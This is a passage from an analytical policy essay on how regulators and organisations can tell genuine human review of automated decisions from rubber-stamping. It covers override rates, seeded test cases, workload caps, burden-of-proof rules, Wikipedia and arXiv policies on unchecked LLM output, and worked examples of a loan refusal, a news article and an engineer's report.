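Setting a target for overrides because the current rate looks suspiciously low can make decisions worse. If a system errs in 1% of 10,000 cases and managers expect staff to override 3%, even reviewers who catch all 100 errors would have to change 200 correct decisions to reach 300. They could also meet the target with harmless edits, unless the organisation counts only substantive changes.

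Override counts also mislead when a second machine suggests the changes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by how easily people can reverse them. Shaad Sufi, one of its authors, reviewed a draft register of software tools, and only 75 of the 148 final ratings matched the draft. If reported alone, the 49% change rate would suggest a vigorous review, but Sufi had approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. The paper discloses this and states that the match rate is not an estimate of accuracy.

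Reviewers can easily satisfy a minimum review time, such as a "confirm" button that stays disabled for five minutes, by opening the file and doing something else. They can also satisfy a simple log by opening every attachment for a few seconds. Tracking scrolling and mouse movements would make a review harder to fake, but it would subject honest staff to close surveillance, and people could learn to imitate those signals too.

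Test cases lose their value when reviewers recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 projected images and judged about 34% to contain visual faults or unrealistic scenes. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners could learn to look for the faults instead of the weapons. They also come to recognise repeated images, so testers have to keep replacing them.

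In an office, a seeded file might stand out because its reference number is out of sequence or the applicant doesn't appear in other databases. A real case with one fact changed would be harder to recognise. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. Managers can also inflate a catch rate by planting easy errors, which is a good reason to let someone outside the department choose the errors.

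Language models have made written reasons easier to fake. A reviewer can ask a model to justify a refusal and receive a paragraph that cites the right documents and varies its wording from case to case. Text analysis is unlikely to detect this reliably. An auditor could pick recent decisions without warning and ask the reviewer to explain them in person, much as licensing boards question engineers about plans they have sealed. Reviewers forget cases, so a vague answer about one file proves little, but someone who cannot explain any of ten decisions from the previous day probably did not make them.

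### Costs and weaknesses

| Measure | What it can detect | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Almost total agreement with the machine | Very low if the software records changes | Says little without an independent error rate, and quotas distort it |
| Independent re-examination | The system's error rate and the errors reviewers missed | High, about 100 hours for 400 files at 15 minutes each | Needs an agreed standard, and large samples when errors are rare |
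| Seeded errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Moderate to high, since cases must be realistic and never take effect | Reviewers may recognise them, or they may be easier than real errors |
| Time per case | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Low | An idle screen looks like careful reading |
| Log of opened documents | Evidence the reviewer never consulted | Low to moderate | Opening a document is not reading it |
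| Reasons in the reviewer's own words | Decisions with no link to the facts of the case | Moderate, a few minutes per case plus auditing | A reviewer can invent reasons afterwards or have AI write them |
| Comparison with blind decisions | How far the machine's output changes what people decide | High, since some staff must work without the output | Measures influence, which may be good or bad |

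## How could rules separate substantive review from nominal review?

Unless a rule attaches consequences to the results, an organisation can measure its reviews in these ways and change nothing. Lawmakers can describe what a good review involves, decide who must prove that one took place, or impose the same duties whether or not a person checked the machine's output. The best choice depends largely on who can see how the reviewer worked.

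### Criteria for the reviewer and the process

The Dutch data protection authority published a detailed guide to good reviewing in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guide has four parts:

- **People:** reviewers need to understand AI and consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.
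- **Technology and design:** screens should present data in context and discourage automation bias.
- **Process:** reviewers need suitable timing, manageable workloads and genuine authority to override.
- **Governance:** organisations need written policies, training and monitoring, including of override rates.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, explains these parts through questions and examples. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a manager sees that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but can't use their formal authority because nobody has shown them how to correct the system.

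The draft also addresses what reviewers see on the screen, where a red risk score can suggest fraud before they have read anything. One remedy is to mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume something is wrong with everyone they see.

Criteria like these address the causes of nominal review, which an inspector looking at a single file would miss. But they are hard to enforce. The draft describes itself as "not a checklist", and an organisation could answer every question plausibly without changing how its staff work. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents raised another difficulty: meaningful intervention becomes impossible if nobody can understand the algorithm's data and processes.

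*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defends deliberately vague words like "sufficient" because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. A factory worker may need only a stop button, while a doctor needs the patient's history. This is a good defence of vague wording in guidance, but an authority must identify a specific breach to fine someone. Such criteria are therefore more useful when another rule makes the organisation prove that it met them.

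### Who has to prove that a review was substantive?

A burden-of-proof rule treats output as automated unless the organisation shows otherwise. The Amsterdam appeal court took roughly this approach when Uber could not show what its reviewers had contributed.

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has put similar pressure on the national tax administration, the Belastingdienst, which uses automated tools to select cases for checking. A letter from the Belastingdienst lists the authority's concerns, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did. The authority did not have to establish which was true before it acted, and it did not declare the decisions automated. In its own letter, the authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test the tools against the legal requirements.

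It makes sense for the organisation to carry the burden of proof because it has the logs, the staffing figures and the reviewers. The person affected may not even know they have a right to human intervention. Nearly two in five people in a Dutch study did not, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*.

The main objection is that such a rule rewards paperwork. A small housing association might lose because it kept poor records of a conscientious reviewer's work, while a bank might win with thorough records of superficial reviews. Authorities can reduce this problem by accepting other evidence, such as a reviewer's answers about recent cases or, as in the Uber case, an undisputed interview.

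A rule also has to specify what the organisation must prove. If an auditor samples 100 refusals and finds that staff properly reviewed 95, the process looks sound, but the applicants behind the other five still did not get a proper review. A sensible rule would accept a sample as evidence about the process but require evidence about the individual file when someone complains.

### Records and reasons for each case

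Organisations can meet that burden more easily if reviewers make a record at the time. Colorado's draft rules, for example, require timestamps, a list of the evidence and written reasons when a consumer asks for a review.

The usual objection to making reviewers note the evidence and their reasons is the time it takes. If each note takes two minutes, 10,000 refusals require 333 hours. The notes add a fifth to the work of staff who already spend ten minutes on each file, but multiply by seven the work of staff who click "confirm" after 20 seconds. The requirement therefore adds proportionally more time to nominal review, unless reviewers have a machine write the notes too.

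Records meant to show whether reviewers override the system can also discourage them from doing so. In Poland, the clerks' handbook warned that the system would log every change. One adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to the research that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers who have to file a report after an override may leave an error alone if they doubt they can explain their decision. If reviewers also had to give reasons for agreeing with the system, overriding it would be less of a burden by comparison.

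News organisations object to keeping approval records because of press freedom as well as cost. Press groups feared that officials would use the records to supervise editors, and the EU's final labelling code does not require a record of each review. As a compromise, publishers could keep the approval date and the approved version themselves, and an authority could see them only if it already had evidence of unreviewed text. A court could decide disputes over confidential sources.

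### Workload limits and required tests

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that less time makes intervention less meaningful, but its draft sets no minimum review time because "there is no ideal time unit". The authority instead asks how many cases reviewers handle each day and whether they have a quota.

Some regulators limit how many items a person may review in a day. US federal rules for medical laboratories let a person screen at most 100 cervical smear slides by hand in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Someone who screens 100 slides in eight hours has just under five minutes for each. Under the rules, this limit is an absolute maximum and not a performance target. Screeners must also pass a regular proficiency test on slides with known answers.

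Loan files and insurance claims vary more than slides do, so a single daily cap would be too strict for simple cases and too generous for difficult ones. A cap can still exclude impossibly fast reviews without defining a good one. Even a lenient limit of 200 refusals a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, would allow only 8,000 over 40 working days. One Cigna doctor signed 121,000 in two months, according to figures ProPublica obtained.

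Testing can show whether reviewers notice anything, which a time limit can't. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, after nearly 20 minutes in autonomous mode. It would have complied with a rule that only required a person behind the wheel. EU airports already have to test their baggage screeners, but no general rule requires similar tests for people who review decisions.

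Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, wants technical standards to make organisations disclose how well their human overseers perform. He also raises the main objection to relying on tests, which is that a score could create "illusions of normative certainty". People agree fairly easily that an injury is a bad outcome, but much less easily on which loan decision is fair. Testers can partly avoid this problem by planting errors that nobody disputes, such as another applicant's income in the file. However, these tests would provide little evidence of whether reviewers notice unfairness, and organisations should not claim otherwise.

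Requiring more reviewers is easier to enforce than testing them, but it is a poor substitute. The EU's AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems. Laux objects that pooling the judgements of only two people almost never improves accuracy, and suggests adding a third if accuracy is the aim.

### Signs that nobody checked the output

Wikipedia's volunteers can't see how a contributor worked, so they look at the text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that they adopted a rule for AI-generated articles in August 2025. The rule, known as G15, lets an administrator skip the usual week-long discussion and delete "LLM-generated pages without human review".

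Wikipedia's speedy deletion policy for AI-generated articles requires fairly blatant evidence that no one reviewed the text. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the examples of a leftover phrase like "Here is your Wikipedia article on", a citation to a nonexistent paper, and beetle research cited in a computer science article. Promotional adjectives or curly quotation marks are not enough on their own, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

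arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, announced a harsher penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that authors take full responsibility for a paper's contents however they generated them. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output, they face a one-year ban, as FlowingData (2026) reports. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them. Invented references count as evidence, and so does a leftover note telling the authors to fill in a table with real numbers from their experiments, according to Research Information. A moderator has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal, Particle.news reports. In July, arXiv's scientific director described the same threshold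 to CERN Courier (2026).

These rules take little effort to apply and don't burden careful people. Dietterich draws a wider conclusion from a single sign, writing that "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is a reasonable basis for rejecting the paper, although a careful co-author may be penalized for a section that someone else wrote.

Such rules are hard to enforce. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's rule but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Obvious signs of unchecked machine output, such as invented references, are also disappearing. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from newer AI research tools and found that the tools almost never invented one but still cited real papers for claims the papers did not support, much as lawyers' filings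 now attribute false statements to real cases.

Wikipedia has since gone further, and by June 2026 it largely prohibited using language models to write or rewrite article content. According to its page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may revert a user's edits without reviewing each one once they have established that the user has a history of AI use. Anyone can restore the material after checking that the sources support it and revising the text where necessary. A history of AI use thus shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the user's edits. Some accurate edits will be lost, but volunteers no longer have to spend far longer checking text than its contributor spent generating it.

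### Duties that apply with or without a reviewer

A nominal reviewer is worth paying for only if the human step changes how the law treats the system's output. Lawmakers can remove this gain by attaching duties to the use of the system. For example, Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Laux points out that Article 14, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, applies whatever the degree of human involvement, so it also covers systems that only make recommendations.

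The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took a similar position in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checking. It advised that organisations must examine the risk of discrimination beforehand, even if a person reviews the selected cases. This makes sense because even a fair review of those cases might not reveal that the tool had picked far too many people from one neighbourhood.

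There is a good case for also applying the duty to explain a decision whether or not a human reviewed it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch data protection authority sees explanations as a way for people to check their data and challenge the result. Someone whom a clerk refused because of a score needs an explanation as much as someone whom the program refused directly.

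Unconditional duties have drawbacks. If publishers have to label every machine-written article, those that check each figure get no credit for it, and readers may stop noticing a label they see everywhere. Firms would also shift to arguing about whether the system influenced the outcome at all, as they can under Colorado's new act. But that is usually easier to investigate than how careful a review was. Logs can record that a program scored an applicant and that the clerk opened the score, but not how hard the clerk thought about it. Lawmakers can also still reward careful review, for instance by requiring fewer outside audits of organisations whose reviewers do well in tests.

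### Should institutions have to justify the system first?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that better definitions of review do not address a larger problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and finds that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. Oversight policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems.

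Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud-prediction tool that wrongly flags many families. When critics object, the agency replies that an official checks every flag. That reply may end the argument and leave the tool unchanged, even if the official has eight minutes per family and rarely disagrees with the tool. Giving the official more training would not settle whether the agency should be predicting fraud this way at all.

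Green would therefore require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Without such evidence, the agency should presume that the oversight doesn't work. The public would then have a chance to review the justification.

Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. They also describe designs that use people more selectively. In one, the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This design has improved accuracy on certain tasks.

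On this account, an overseer is effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Legal definitions usually cover power and knowledge but say little about intentions. An admissions officer with full authority and all the facts could still use them to overrule good rankings of Black applicants. A more ordinary problem is a conflict between duties. A recruiter may be expected both to invite only the strongest candidates and to correct unfair scores, but correcting a score can mean inviting someone who looks weaker on paper.

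Laux agrees with much of Green's proposal and, like Green, trusts institutions more than individual reviewers. He suggests designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with appeals, published test results and outside auditors who are rotated so that they do not grow too close to their clients. He accepts that rotation may reduce auditors' expertise. But he regards human control of technology as the essence of oversight, so he does not think poor performance justifies removing people.

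These replies weaken Green's argument less than they may seem to. Green asks for evidence about the particular system, and the fact that some operators catch errors does not show that a given agency's staff will. The remaining dispute is over what should happen while nobody has that evidence. For decisions that can take away someone's income, Green's answer is better, because the agency, unlike the claimant, can run a pilot, as Austria's employment service did. For a tool that sorts routine correspondence, a full justification would probably take more work than it was worth.

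### How organisations respond to strict and weak tests

A weak legal test encourages the rubber-stamping that Wagner calls quasi-automation. If the law accepts a review of a few seconds, a company that pays for ten-minute reviews is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

A strict test may not lead to better reviews. For the imaginary British lender with 10,000 refusals a year, nominal review would save £2,820 compared with open automation, with staff time at £30 an hour. A 3% chance of a £100,000 fine would outweigh that saving. But the lender would then switch to open automation, because reading every file would still cost about £45,600 more.

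After the switch, applicants would at least know that a machine had refused them, but only those who complained would get help. If hurried reviewers had caught even one in five of 500 wrongful refusals, they would have helped 100 people without any of them having to complain.

Lawmakers who want people to read the files have to require it for particular decisions, as California does when insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary. Where lawmakers accept automation, duties that apply whether or not a person reviews the decision do less harm than a strict test of what counts as human review, because a lender then gains no legal advantage by dropping an imperfect human check.

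### A refusal, an article and an engineer's report

Machine output can be an automated loan refusal, a news article about a town's budget, or a footbridge safety report that a language model drafted and an engineer signed.

| Type of rule | Loan refusal | News article | Engineer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the review | Useful as the standard the lender has to prove | Useful if limited to checking facts | Strong, if the engineer must have directed the work |
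| Burden of proof on the organisation | Strong, since the lender holds the evidence | Suitable once there are signs of neglect | Strong, since the engineer can answer questions |
| Records for each case | Short reasons for every refusal | Date and approved version | Calculations and site notes |
| Workload limits and tests | Strong, because the volume is high | Weak, and intrusive in a newsroom | A limit helps if an employer sets the pace |
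| Signs in the output | Weak, because refusal letters are short and private | Strong, because anyone can read the article | Useful, but possibly too late |
| Duties regardless of review | Strong, since applicants need an explanation either way | A label would show origin but not accuracy | Strong, since the signer is liable either way |

When a lender refuses an application, the rules should first require it to give the applicant notice, an explanation and a way to reach a person, whatever the clerk did. If the lender also claims that the clerk made the decision, it should have to prove this with the clerk's reasons and the results of regular tests. A lender with thousands of similar files can test the clerk by planting errors among them at a tolerable cost, and a rejected applicant has no other way to find out how the clerk reviewed the file.

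The best starting point for the article is its text, because readers, rivals and the town's officials can all check it. If it contains an invented quotation or a leftover chatbot comment, the publisher should lose the benefit of the doubt. The authority could then ask for proof that someone had reviewed the publisher's other AI-written articles, much as Wikipedia does with a user's earlier edits. Publishers whose articles show no such signs would not have to open their newsrooms to officials. This approach would miss an unread article with no visible errors, but such an article would do less harm than an inaccurate one. If the aim is to tell readers who wrote the article, the label has to stay even after a person has reviewed it.

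The engineer's report needs a stricter process than either, because one missed crack could kill someone and the error may not be visible in the text. A licensing board could also question the signer about individual reports, because there are few enough of them. The engineer should have to show involvement from the inspection onwards, as the rule of responsible charge already requires, and explain why the report reaches its conclusion. Planted errors would work poorly here, because an engineer who signs 30 reports a year would take decades to produce a reliable score. If an employer expects five signed reports a day, the board should be able to act against the employer as well.
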